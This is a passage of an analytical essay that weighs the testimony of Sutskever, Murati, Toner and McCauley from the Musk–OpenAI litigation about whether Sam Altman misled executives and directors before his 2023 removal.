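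The reason Sutskever gave for reversing himself was that he had misjudged the staff and preferred OpenAI with Altman to no OpenAI. In the reported testimony, he doesn't say he had come to doubt the memo's contents. His public statement of regret for his "participation in the board's actions", quoted by Reuters, doesn't mention the memo's accusations either.

Sutskever's farewell is harder to reconcile with the memo. When he left in May 2024, he posted that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under the leadership of Altman, Brockman and Murati (Fortune, 2024). Six months earlier, he had told the directors that Altman should go. Altman's defenders can fairly cite the post, but Sutskever's later sworn testimony should count for more, because people are usually gracious when they leave a company, especially when they own a lot of its stock.

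His deposition suggests another way to reconcile the two. In October 2025 he said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing such a person is like "choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get there. Perhaps his opinion of Altman hadn't changed, but he was no longer confident that a replacement would be better. That's a guess, and the released pages don't include the question that prompted the remark.

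### His shares, his lawyers and his new company

At the end of the deposition, Molo returned to the subject of money. Sutskever confirmed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that its value had risen since he left, but again gave no figure. *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Musk's lawyers argued the stake might influence his testimony, and that a judge rejected the objection that his finances were private. At trial, Sutskever said his shares were worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. WIRED describes him as one of the largest known individual shareholders.

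Sutskever's stake, worth $4 billion in 2023 according to the unsealed court papers, gave him a reason to leave Altman alone, since firing a successful chief executive could reduce its value. This makes his vote look sincere, though less so than if he had foreseen the staff revolt. Once the staff threatened to leave, the same stake gave him a reason to reverse himself. Molo asked whether he had been concerned about losing his equity on the Saturday after the firing, and he said he was not. That answer doesn't cover Monday, when the danger to the company was much clearer and he changed sides.

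By the time Sutskever testified, his shares gave him a reason to want Musk to lose. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit $150 billion, according to Reuters. WIRED values OpenAI's for-profit arm at $850 billion, so Sutskever owned about 0.8 percent of it. If that arm had paid the entire sum and its shareholders had borne the loss in proportion to their stakes, he would have lost roughly $1.2 billion. This is a crude estimate, and undoing the for-profit conversion, which Musk also wanted, might have cost Sutskever more.

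When Sutskever was asked who was paying his lawyers, one of them, Agnolucci, first told him not to answer and then changed her mind. He said that he wasn't sure and had received no bills, but thought OpenAI was probably paying because "I don't know who else it would be." Companies often cover legal costs for former directors and officers, so this would not be sinister, but it would give him another reason to go easy on OpenAI. He also testified that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers, and that he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone there.

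Sutskever also has interests that could bias him against OpenAI. He runs Safe Superintelligence, a competing AI company he started after leaving. He has been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the removal, as one of OpenAI's own lawyers said in court, and at the deposition he thought it had been ten months or a year since he last spoke to Altman. In 2023 he also had a personal grievance, because he believed that Altman was setting Pachocki against him. And since he voted for the removal and then helped to undo it, it would suit him if his concerns were seen as right and the plan's failure as other people's fault. His complaints about an inexperienced board support that version of events, so they deserve some caution.

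### In front of the jury

Musk's side called Sutskever, who testified in person for about an hour on 11 May 2026. Because of Sutskever's shares, Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness, which would have let them ask him leading questions. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused, but she gave the lawyers on both sides extra leeway because of what she called his "unique position".

At trial, he repeated his deposition on most points. He stood by his reasons for supporting the removal, and he again called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He added a new complaint, that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". He was milder about the idea of merging with Anthropic, saying he was "not excited" about it, whereas in the deposition he had said he was "very unhappy".

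Sutskever's testimony hurt Altman on character but helped OpenAI on the claims the jury had to decide. He testified that he knew of no promise to Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. If he had cared only about his shares, he would have been kinder to Altman. Still, he could hardly have disowned a memo that the lawyers on both sides had read, so confirming it was less of a sacrifice than it might seem.

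The jurors may never have heard Sutskever's concessions about sourcing. Courthouse News describes Eddy asking him about an early proposal to merge with Tesla and about OpenAI's need for money. Courthouse News, Reuters, AP, WIRED and Piedmont Exedra don't mention any question at trial about Lightcap, Kwon or Yoon. Eddy may have asked about them and the reporters left it out, or she may have decided to use a short examination for Musk's actual claims.

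Explaining at trial why he had supported the firing, Sutskever said that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help anyone reach a grand goal. He was describing misinformed executives, and he does not say in any of the reported testimony that Altman gave the independent directors false information. Directors also learn about a company from its executives, so an executive who believes something false about a safety review can repeat it to a director in good faith. But the released deposition and the press accounts of the trial contain no example from Sutskever of that happening.

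## What did Murati report, and how firm is her account?

Sutskever took so much of his memo from Mira Murati that its reliability depends largely on hers. She is a much better witness than he is to the most serious episode, about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, because Altman was talking to her. She had also put her criticisms of Altman in writing more than a year before the board removed him.

### Her complaints of September 2022

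In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field quotes from a list of complaints that Murati wrote on 30 September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" produced chaos and churn. She said the company talked about focus but tried to do everything fast, because people were repeatedly pressured to change priorities. She thought Altman and the executives disagreed about how much the applied AI team mattered. She also objected that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that in Altman's view "it didn't matter how we got to this number".

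Some of what Murati reported was personal. Altman was apparently raising concerns about her area with other people, and she wanted to hear them from him. "I don't want to find out from others," she wrote, adding that this undermined the company's leadership.

The closest Murati came to a complaint about honesty was that Altman told her things that seemed to conflict. He would say that the company was too slow or that somebody was failing, but also that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. This is an annoying habit in a boss, but Altman wasn't hiding much if he admitted he might be wrong. She wanted him to "get informed" by coming to her, and to propose changes through official channels.

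None of the passages Field quotes accuses Altman of lying. Perhaps the lies Murati later described hadn't happened yet, or she was being tactful with the person who could fire her. But the list shows that she was unhappy with Altman long before GPT-4 Turbo, so she didn't invent her dissatisfaction afterwards to justify his removal.

The review of Altman that Sutskever included in his memo could be this list or something later, because the lawyers gave no date for it in the released extracts. If it is this list, the retaliation alleged in the memo could have gone on for a year.

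### What she passed on, and to whom

The things Murati reported differ a lot in how well she was placed to know them.

| What Murati reported | To whom | How she knew |
|---|---|---|
| Altman created chaos and undermined her | Altman, in September 2022, and later the court | She worked under him |
| Altman misreported legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo | Sutskever, and later the court | She spoke to both Altman and Kwon |
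| Altman retaliated for her feedback | Sutskever, as far as the memo shows | She was the alleged target |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei against her | Sutskever | She was one of the two people involved |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out | Sutskever | Brad Lightcap told her |
| Stripe more or less fired Brockman | Sutskever | Unclear |

The story of Altman's departure from Y Combinator is among the weakest items, and Murati can't settle it because she wasn't there. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI #16* that Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, disputes the New Yorker's version, but Zvi thinks Graham's objection misdescribes what the magazine wrote.

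Murati also spoke to the independent directors. Toner testified that these conversations "had been a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam", and that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own concerns. Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, quotes a 2024 podcast in which Toner said executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations".

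The directors could therefore question Murati themselves. If they asked her about GPT-4 Turbo, they heard from the person Altman had spoken to, and Sutskever's failure to check matters much less for that item. Neither Field nor Peters reports what she told the directors or when, so it isn't clear whether they asked.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety review

In Murati's account, as Peters reports it, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. She found "misalignment" between the two men and confirmed that what they were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

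Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* also names GPT-4 Turbo as the model Murati testified about, and OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, called the episode "the Turbo matter" when she questioned Sutskever.

At Murati's deposition, a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth when he made that statement to her. She said "No," confirming under oath an allegation that was already public. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* points out that the New Yorker had featured it heavily.

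This is the best-documented incident in the case against Altman. Murati herself heard both Altman's statement and Kwon's contradiction of it, and she kept messages, which Sutskever put in his memo. By her own account, she didn't hear the conversation, if there was one, in which Kwon or another lawyer gave Altman the advice.

The lawyers did not read the messages aloud in the released pages of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, but one of Eddy's questions hints at what Sutskever wrote. She asked whether he knew if Kwon was "in fact" disturbed by his discussions with Altman about the matter. Her wording strongly suggests that the memo described Kwon as disturbed, apparently after he discussed the review directly with Altman. Sutskever got this from Murati, so this is her description of Kwon's feelings, and Kwon might describe them differently.

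Murati testified that she made sure the DSB reviewed the model, and none of the reported testimony contradicts her. The allegation is that Altman said something false that could have led OpenAI to release a model without review. If Murati is right, people who cite this episode as a case of Altman releasing an unreviewed model are wrong.

### Could Altman have misunderstood the advice?

Peters reports no explanation of the episode from Altman or Kwon, but the mismatch Murati described could have arisen without anyone lying. Suppose Kwon told Altman that no law or contract required a review, and Altman shortened this to "legal says we don't need one". When Murati then asked Kwon whether he had cleared the model to skip the DSB, he would truthfully have said no.

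Her wording is consistent with this. "Misalignment" is a mild term for catching the chief executive in a lie, though executives do talk that way. If she sent the model for review "to be safe", as Peters puts it, Kwon may have denied saying a review was unnecessary without telling her it was compulsory.

Eddy may have had another explanation in mind. She asked Sutskever, as an aside, whether he was sure Kwon was general counsel at the time, and he couldn't remember. If someone else was running the legal department, Altman might have got the advice from that person, and Murati would have checked with the wrong lawyer. This explanation fails if Altman named Kwon. Murati testified, according to Peters, that Altman cited the legal department, but the heading in Sutskever's memo refers to "Jason's Opinion". The message or conversation in which Altman made the claim would show whether he named Kwon.

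One reason to doubt that it was a mix-up is that the mistake, if it was one, removed an obstacle before a product launch. That isn't decisive, since honest people also mishear advice as what they hoped to hear. If Kwon really was disturbed, that suggests something worse than a misunderstanding, but the evidence that he was comes from the wording of a question and from Murati.

Dario Amodei's notes contain a similar story that doesn't depend on Murati. According to the New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes, Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that the siblings were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying anything of the kind. One person briefed on the exchange recalled that Altman then denied making the claim. Altman told the magazine that this wasn't quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused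 the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

In both stories, Altman attributes a convenient statement to a colleague, somebody asks the colleague, and the colleague's account doesn't match. Two episodes are harder to explain as mishearing than one. But the Amodeis fell out with Altman and now run a competitor, and Altman disputes their version, so the older story should change a reader's opinion only a little.

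On the reported testimony, Altman's statement was probably false, but it is much less certain that he lied. Anything Kwon told Murati afterwards can show that Altman's account of the advice was wrong, but not whether Altman knew it was. To settle that, we would need to know what Kwon told Altman before Altman spoke to Murati. Murati's "No" is compatible with a lie or a mistake, because someone who is mistaken also fails to tell the truth. Peters treats her answer as testimony that Altman lied, which goes further than the exchange he quotes.

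Even the innocent version reflects badly on Altman. He would have told his chief technology officer that a new model could skip its safety review, based on legal advice he had garbled and not confirmed. A director would reasonably want to know about that. But he would have misinformed an executive, and Murati, in her reported account of the episode, doesn't describe him repeating the claim to the board.

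### What the jury heard on 6 May

Jurors in Oakland watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026, in the second week of the trial. Musk's side did not call her to testify in person. According to the Reuters report carried by The Standard, she said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said he was at times deceptive with her and others, and that he set executives against one another.

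Reuters reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government reported that she said this about Musk. Reuters is probably right, because she had complained about chaos under Altman in her 2022 list.

The charge about opposite statements is more serious than anything Field quotes from that list. Sutskever's firsthand account of the Pachocki episode partly supports it. The New Yorker passages in Zvi's post add that Altman purportedly offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. These two examples are weaker support for Murati's account than they seem, because Farrow and Marantz drew them from the Sutskever and Amodei documents without specifying which, and if they come from Sutskever's, Murati may well have supplied them.

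A lawyer also asked Murati whether, by the fall of 2023, she perceived that Altman was not candid with her, or truthful, or honest. Harrison Dupré quotes her answer as "Not always." Shorter press accounts left unclear whether she meant his candor with her or with others, but the full question asked about his candor "with you". The board's announcement used similar wording about his candor with the board.

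Murati was not a director. In the reported testimony, she never says that she heard Altman tell the directors something false or later learned that he had.

Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job in a complex organization and was asking him to lead with clarity and stop undermining her. Such limited criticism makes her a more believable witness, because she had a commercial reason to make Altman look dangerous. She left OpenAI in 2024 and started a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab.

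An episode in the New Yorker article, also quoted by Zvi, suggests that ideology about safety didn't lead Murati to exaggerate the GPT-4 Turbo episode. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control. Jan Leike, who ran the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati that it wasn't getting what the company had promised. She told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this account is right, she could accept a misleading promise about safety when she thought it was impractical to keep, though that doesn't make her look especially committed to candor.

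### Her conduct during the removal

Field reports that on 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. By Toner's account, Murati had told the board that she didn't want the job unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said Murati did not seem to understand, "either willfully or not", that much of the legitimacy had to come from Murati herself.

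Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive", "remarkably passive" and "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. She said that Murati was watching to see where the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner had a point, because the staff knew Murati and barely knew the independent directors. If Murati had told her team that she, too, had found Altman untruthful, at least some of them would have taken the board's vague announcement more seriously.

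Murati can fairly be called "passive" in how she treated the board's decision, but she moved quickly that weekend to get Altman back. Between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return and what would happen next. Altman asked her to "indicate directionally good or bad", because Microsoft's Satya Nadella and others were anxious. She answered "directionally very bad". The board wanted a new chief executive in place that night and didn't want Altman to join the meeting.

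Altman asked what would make it better and offered to walk away if that would help. Murati replied that the directors were convinced of their decision and wrote, "They've walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you." Altman objected that the board had been telling him all weekend that it wanted him back.

Those texts bear on her later testimony that, according to The Standard, she pressed board members for a fuller justification for the removal. By Sunday night, she was telling Altman that they had given her all their reasons, and some of those reasons had come from her. Her testimony would make sense if she had pressed them earlier in the weekend, or if she had heard their reasons and found them too weak to justify what was happening to the company. But it would be misleading to describe her as an outsider who didn't know why the board was upset.

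In the texts that Field quotes, Murati passes the reasons on to Altman as the board's own, without telling him that she had helped supply them.

She was also texting Nadella, who left most of her messages unanswered. In one, she told him she was "not putting [her] name on this". Field thinks she meant a statement the board issued that Sunday, which stood by the removal and blamed Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board". If so, Murati refused to endorse the directors' charge against Altman. She could have refused without thinking the charge was false. She wanted Altman back, and signing would have made that nearly impossible. She also may not have known how open he had been with the directors, since she wasn't one of them.

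By early Monday, 20 November, Murati had told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". He asked, "For real this time?" She replied that it seemed so, because Sutskever had "signed our petition". She was the first to sign the employees' letter, which drew more than 750 signatures. The letter criticized the way the board had removed Altman and complained that the directors had replaced Murati as interim chief executive against the company's interests. Most of the people who signed it presumably did not know that she had provided much of the evidence against Altman.

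Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the team. She was worried about losing researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

### Does her support for his return undercut her account?

Murati has explained her actions in much the same way each time. In the testimony that the jury watched, she said that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", that she had worried about it "completely blowing up", and that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She gave a similar account at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026. According to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed Bloomberg's report, she said she had felt she must act quickly once she realized that the board's decision could be disastrous for the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen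 apart if she hadn't. She added that, however messy it looked from outside, she had known throughout that she needed to provide continuity and restore order.

This explanation is consistent with what she says about Altman's honesty. She could believe that he wasn't truthful with her about GPT-4 Turbo and still fear that OpenAI wouldn't survive without him in November 2023. Her texts from that weekend also support the explanation, because she was already writing to Microsoft about losing researchers.

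Murati's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo also predates any change of sides on her part, since the screenshots were in Sutskever's memo before Altman's removal. Even if she regretted how the directors used them, that wouldn't alter what Altman had written or what Kwon had told her.

Murati knew more than almost anyone about Altman's alleged untruths, and she still preferred him to the board's plan. The directors had concluded that they couldn't oversee Altman because they couldn't believe him. Murati's support for him suggests that she saw him as a difficult and sometimes dishonest manager whom the company could survive. Her evidence supports that view better than the directors' stronger one.

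Murati's account is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's. He testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman for a long time, while she testified that she wanted Altman to stay. Perhaps her answer concerned only the days after the removal, when the company was in crisis. Perhaps Sutskever did most of the talking in those discussions and took her complaints for agreement. One of them may also be slanting the story, and each has a motive. Sutskever looks less isolated if Murati agreed with him from the start, while she may want to avoid looking disloyal to Altman.

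Field concludes that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story", which is right about her role in the removal. She criticized Altman to his directors, then led the public campaign to bring him back, and by Toner's account had no interest in telling her staff about her earlier criticism. This reflects poorly on her, since she had complained that Altman told different people different things. A reader can therefore reasonably discount what she says about her own motives.

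Her description of what Altman told her deserves more trust. She gave it under oath, she backed it with messages from the time, and she could expect Kwon to contradict her if she had got his part wrong. Speaking against Altman also had consequences for her. The New Yorker reported that after she left OpenAI, Josh Kushner, an ally of Altman's, called to say he was "concerned about" her "reputation" and that former colleagues saw her as an "enemy". A representative for Kushner said this account did not "convey full context", and Altman said he was unaware of the call.

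## What were the directors themselves told?

Murati and Sutskever mostly described what Altman told his colleagues. The independent directors complained about their own dealings with him, which are closer to the subject of the board's public charge. Altman reportedly told them that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it hadn't. He reportedly did not tell them about an unapproved test of the model in India or his ownership of a venture fund with OpenAI's name. Shortly before the removal, he allegedly gave one director a false account of what another had said.

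Sutskever's memos may contain further examples. Farrow and Marantz, who read them for The New Yorker, write that Sutskever accuses Altman in them of misrepresenting facts to board members as well as to executives. That goes beyond anything in the deposition extracts. But their one-line summary gives no example, and because Sutskever sat on the board, it could refer to something as minor as what Altman told him about Pachocki.

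Toner and McCauley first gave their side in May 2024, in an Economist article where they complained in general terms of a long-standing pattern of behavior that had weakened the board's oversight. Toner was more specific a few days later in a podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Hagey's Wall Street Journal article supplied many of the details in March 2025. Jurors watched parts of both former directors' depositions on 6 and 7 May 2026.

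Toner repeated under oath her best-known complaint, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), and Shivon Zilis, also a director then, testified to the board's "extreme concern". Zilis is not a neutral witness. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

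### The GPT-4 features

At a board meeting in December 2022, about three months before GPT-4 came out, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of the model. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, according to The New Yorker. One let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

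In Hagey's version, as summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. This is consistent with the other version, in which two features were unapproved. The committee seems to have been the DSB. *OpenAI #12*, Zvi's item-by-item summary of Hagey's article, uses "joint safety board" both for this committee and for the body that Altman allegedly told Murati GPT-4 Turbo could skip, which Murati called the DSB.

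In the 2024 podcast, Toner said only that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. One of those occasions presumably involved the features. The later accounts add detail without contradicting her.

This incident matches the board's charge more closely than any other. Altman made a factual statement about safety to the directors at a board meeting, and a director checked it and found it false. The evidence doesn't depend on Murati or on anyone's interpretation of a private chat. It should also be easy to test, because Zvi puts the board at nine members before three of Altman's allies left, so as many as eight other people could have heard what he said. None of the published accounts quotes any of them, including those on good terms with Altman, disputing Toner's version.

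The story is weaker because the press reports of Toner's testimony don't show her repeating it under oath. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), also quotes a remark of hers that helps Altman a little, that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If they were slapdash in late 2022, Altman could have honestly mistaken a favorable discussion for an approval. He would still have given the directors an assurance he hadn't checked, on a subject they had few other ways to learn about. The approvals Toner asked for would show how easy the mistake was to make, but nobody seems to have published them.

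### The test in India

The New Yorker reported that McCauley learned of the Indian test as she left that same meeting, when an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it.

Windows Central, which relies on Hagey's article, describes the incident as a test of the unreleased GPT-4 without proper approval from the joint safety board. It doesn't name the director but otherwise gives the same account, in which an employee told an independent director about the test after a meeting that Altman had attended. "GPT-4" and "an early version of ChatGPT" may refer to the same model. Zvi says the test took the form of Sydney, the name Microsoft had used for its Bing chatbot, and a journalist could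 use either description for a chatbot running on GPT-4.

More importantly, the accounts differ on who was responsible. Zvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. In the other two accounts, Microsoft launched it, and Altman's fault was failing to tell the board. Hiding his own decision to skip a review would be much worse than failing to report a partner's. Zvi has long argued that Altman deserved to be fired, so the milder wording is probably safer.

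Altman's silence could have misled the directors only if he knew about the test, and he very likely did. The employee called it "the breach", as if people at the company already used that name for it, and a chief executive would normally hear about his largest partner releasing his newest model early. But no message in the published accounts shows when he found out.

Altman could also have known that Microsoft had gone ahead without the panel and thought it unimportant. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that it was "kind of completely ignored", which suggests that management wasn't treating it as an emergency. That excuse is weaker because safety approvals came up at the meeting. Altman was assuring the directors that the panel had approved GPT-4's features, and he had an obvious opportunity to tell them what Microsoft had done.

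McCauley is the ideal witness because she heard both what Altman told the board and what the employee said. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a report on the trial, lists India among the red flags behind the firing just before it describes her testimony. But it does not clearly attribute the point to her, and the testimony it quotes is more general.

The New Yorker also quotes two emails from around that time. Jan Leike, later one of the leaders of the superalignment team, wrote to board members after GPT-4's release that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". McCauley wrote to the other directors that the board should be "increasing its level of scrutiny". Leike's complaint was about priorities rather than honesty. But the emails make it unlikely that the directors invented their worries later to justify firing Altman, and they show that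 Murati and Sutskever weren't the only people at OpenAI bringing problems to the board.

### The Startup Fund

Toner said in 2024 that Altman constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. According to Zvi, Hagey's article also reports that Altman owned the fund and did not disclose it, and includes Altman's explanation that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.

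Altman gave much the same explanation at trial, testifying that he "temporarily held the gp position" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). A general partner, or "gp", controls an investment fund and ordinarily takes a share of its profits. Altman said he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that having anyone else hold the position would have had bad tax consequences. He also said he never received any money from the fund.

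The two sides therefore agree on the central fact, which makes the fund the best established of these incidents. But they describe it differently: "owned" suggests that Altman could have kept the profits, while "held the position" suggests a formality. The fund's legal documents would show what he was entitled to. His testimony that he received nothing doesn't show this, because a young fund may pay out nothing for years.

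Altman's explanation, if true, is a good reason for holding the position, but it is not a reason for keeping it from the directors. A temporary arrangement made for tax purposes is easy to describe in an email, and a director who had heard Altman say he had no financial interest in OpenAI would want to know about it even if Altman earned nothing from it. Altman may also have thought of the fund as paperwork and never considered telling the board. In the reported testimony, nobody asks him why he didn't tell them.

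In The Verge's posts on Toner's deposition, Field and Lopatto (2026) write that Altman was removed "primarily" because he hadn't been entirely candid about his interests in the fund. "Primarily" is the reporter's word, and it conflicts with Toner's testimony that there was no single cause. Her testimony is the better guide, but the summary does suggest that the fund took up a good part of her deposition.

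Zilis raised a different financial worry, about a possible deal between OpenAI and the nuclear energy company Helion, in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She testified that the idea "felt super out of left field". Directors should worry about a conflict of interest like this, but Zilis seems to have known about the investments, so it is weak evidence that Altman concealed things.

### Two other things the board learned late

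The New Yorker reported that when Altman was becoming chief executive, he secretly agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both of them thought it necessary. All three men confirmed to the magazine that the pact existed. Other directors were alarmed when they found out, because Altman had in effect chosen his own small board.

Brockman called the pact informal and "purely altruistic", and said Altman had volunteered it over their objections. Altman disputed the magazine's description and said he took the job only because others asked him to. The promise didn't stop the board from firing him, so the harm was limited. The directors still had reason to want to know that the chief executive had promised two of their colleagues a private veto over his job. If this was a failure of candor, Sutskever and Brockman shared in it. Sutskever later accused Altman of dishonesty but didn't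 mention his own part in the arrangement in the released testimony.

Hagey also reports an allegation that Altman tried to stop information from reaching the directors. According to Zvi's summary, Murati complained to Altman about his management, and he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. This may be the "subtle retaliation" in Sutskever's memo.

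If Altman was using those meetings to get that promise, this would be stronger evidence of intent than anything about GPT-4 or India, because pressuring someone into silence is deliberate, while failing to mention a product test could be an oversight. But someone from human resources often sits in when a manager and an employee are quarreling, and the meetings could have gone back to normal because the quarrel had cooled. Murati's reported testimony doesn't include the promise. Diane Yoon, the human resources executive who attended meetings between the two, could say what Altman asked for.

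### Did McCauley want Toner off the board?

After Toner published her October 2023 article, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, according to Zvi's summary of Hagey's account. McCauley had not said this. Toner's deposition contained the same story, and Field and Lopatto report that the director, whom they don't name, denied making the remark.

In the 2024 podcast, Toner accused Altman of lying to "other board members", in the plural, to push her out. The later accounts identify only one director, Sutskever, who heard the claim about McCauley. Perhaps Altman told directors different things, or Toner was speaking imprecisely. The number matters because a second director who heard the claim could confirm Sutskever's account.

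The accounts also differ on what Altman allegedly said. In Hagey's account, he attributed to McCauley the opinion that Toner should go. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* says he lied about McCauley's "intention to remove" Toner, which sounds more like a plan. Someone could more easily mistake a critical remark about Toner's article for an opinion that she should go than for a plan to remove her.

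McCauley knows firsthand what she said about Toner, and Sutskever knows what Altman told him. Toner has talked about it most, but as far as anyone has reported, she heard neither conversation, so her sworn account is secondhand on both points. Sutskever's account would be the most useful. He has testified about discussing Toner's departure with Altman, but press reports of his testimony don't mention Altman quoting McCauley.

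Altman might have heard McCauley criticize the article and exaggerated that into support for his own position, though no published account says she criticized it. Sutskever might also have misremembered, and by then he had wanted Altman gone for about a year. But McCauley could have immediately checked any story he invented, and he is less likely to have been trying to protect Toner because he had supported her departure himself.

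Altman wanted Toner off the board, and Brockman testified that he also supported removing her, without giving a reason, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Altman is accused of making up a vote. Trying to persuade directors that a colleague should leave was not in itself improper for a chief executive.

Zvi thinks this incident alone justified firing Altman, because a chief executive who lies to directors about each other to change the board is attacking the body that supervises him. That is right if Altman knew the statement was false. It could have changed the board's membership, which is more serious than leading directors to misjudge a product, as the false statement about GPT-4's features could have done. Toner cast one of the four votes against Altman. The evidence for this incident is weaker than the evidence about the fund, because no published document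 records the conversation. At trial Altman said, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, but Lopatto and Field don't connect that remark to this conversation.

### When do small incidents add up?

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner said the directors used the phrase "a pattern of behavior". She also testified that being left uninformed led her to believe Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee the company. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which Piedmont Exedra lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of senior leaders. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior, and said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him.

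McCauley knew firsthand whether she trusted Altman. She was in a worse position to testify that employees had copied him and created "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit", a claim about hundreds of people, because she didn't work at OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that the board heard about this culture from others.

An argument from a pattern can be sound even if every incident in it has a possible innocent explanation. Suppose each incident is twice as likely if Altman deliberately misled the board as if he was careless. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance of deliberate deception should raise that to about 18 percent after one incident and 64 percent after four independent ones. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why the directors could reasonably be alarmed by a list of incidents that were not alarming individually.

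The calculation depends on the evidence being independent, and much of Sutskever's memo falls short of that because so many of its items came from Murati. The directors' own incidents are more independent.

| Incident | How the directors knew | Sworn accounts in press reports | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features | Toner asked for documentation | None | Approval records, unpublished |
| India test | An employee told McCauley | None clearly attributed | No record of what Altman knew |
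| Startup Fund | Unclear | Toner and Altman | The fund's legal papers |
| Toner's seat | Sutskever and McCauley | Toner, and apparently McCauley | None known |

None of these four depends on Murati. They reached the board in at least three ways, and Altman confirms that he controlled the fund. This strengthens the directors' case, but people who have read only about Sutskever's secondhand sources can easily miss it.

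The accounts are less independent of each other by the time they reach the public. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* reports that Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders, and Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people. They may well have spoken to the same few former directors about the GPT-4 features. Their agreement is reassuring about the accuracy of the reporting, but it may not add a second witness. Toner has more to lose by lying under oath than on a podcast, but when she repeats the same claims in both, they are still one person's account.

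The directors also picked these incidents out of everything Altman told them. Over several years, any chief executive will get some things wrong, and a director who suspects him will remember those. To judge the pattern, one would want to know how often Altman briefed the board accurately and how often he volunteered bad news, but nobody has published such a count.

Carelessness is a less plausible explanation because all the errors were convenient for Altman. Approved features caused less trouble than unapproved ones, an undisclosed test and fund raised no awkward questions, and a second director's support would have made it easier to push Toner out. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes go the other way, with Altman telling the board that a feature lacked approval when it had it. He may have made some of those too, and nobody recorded them.

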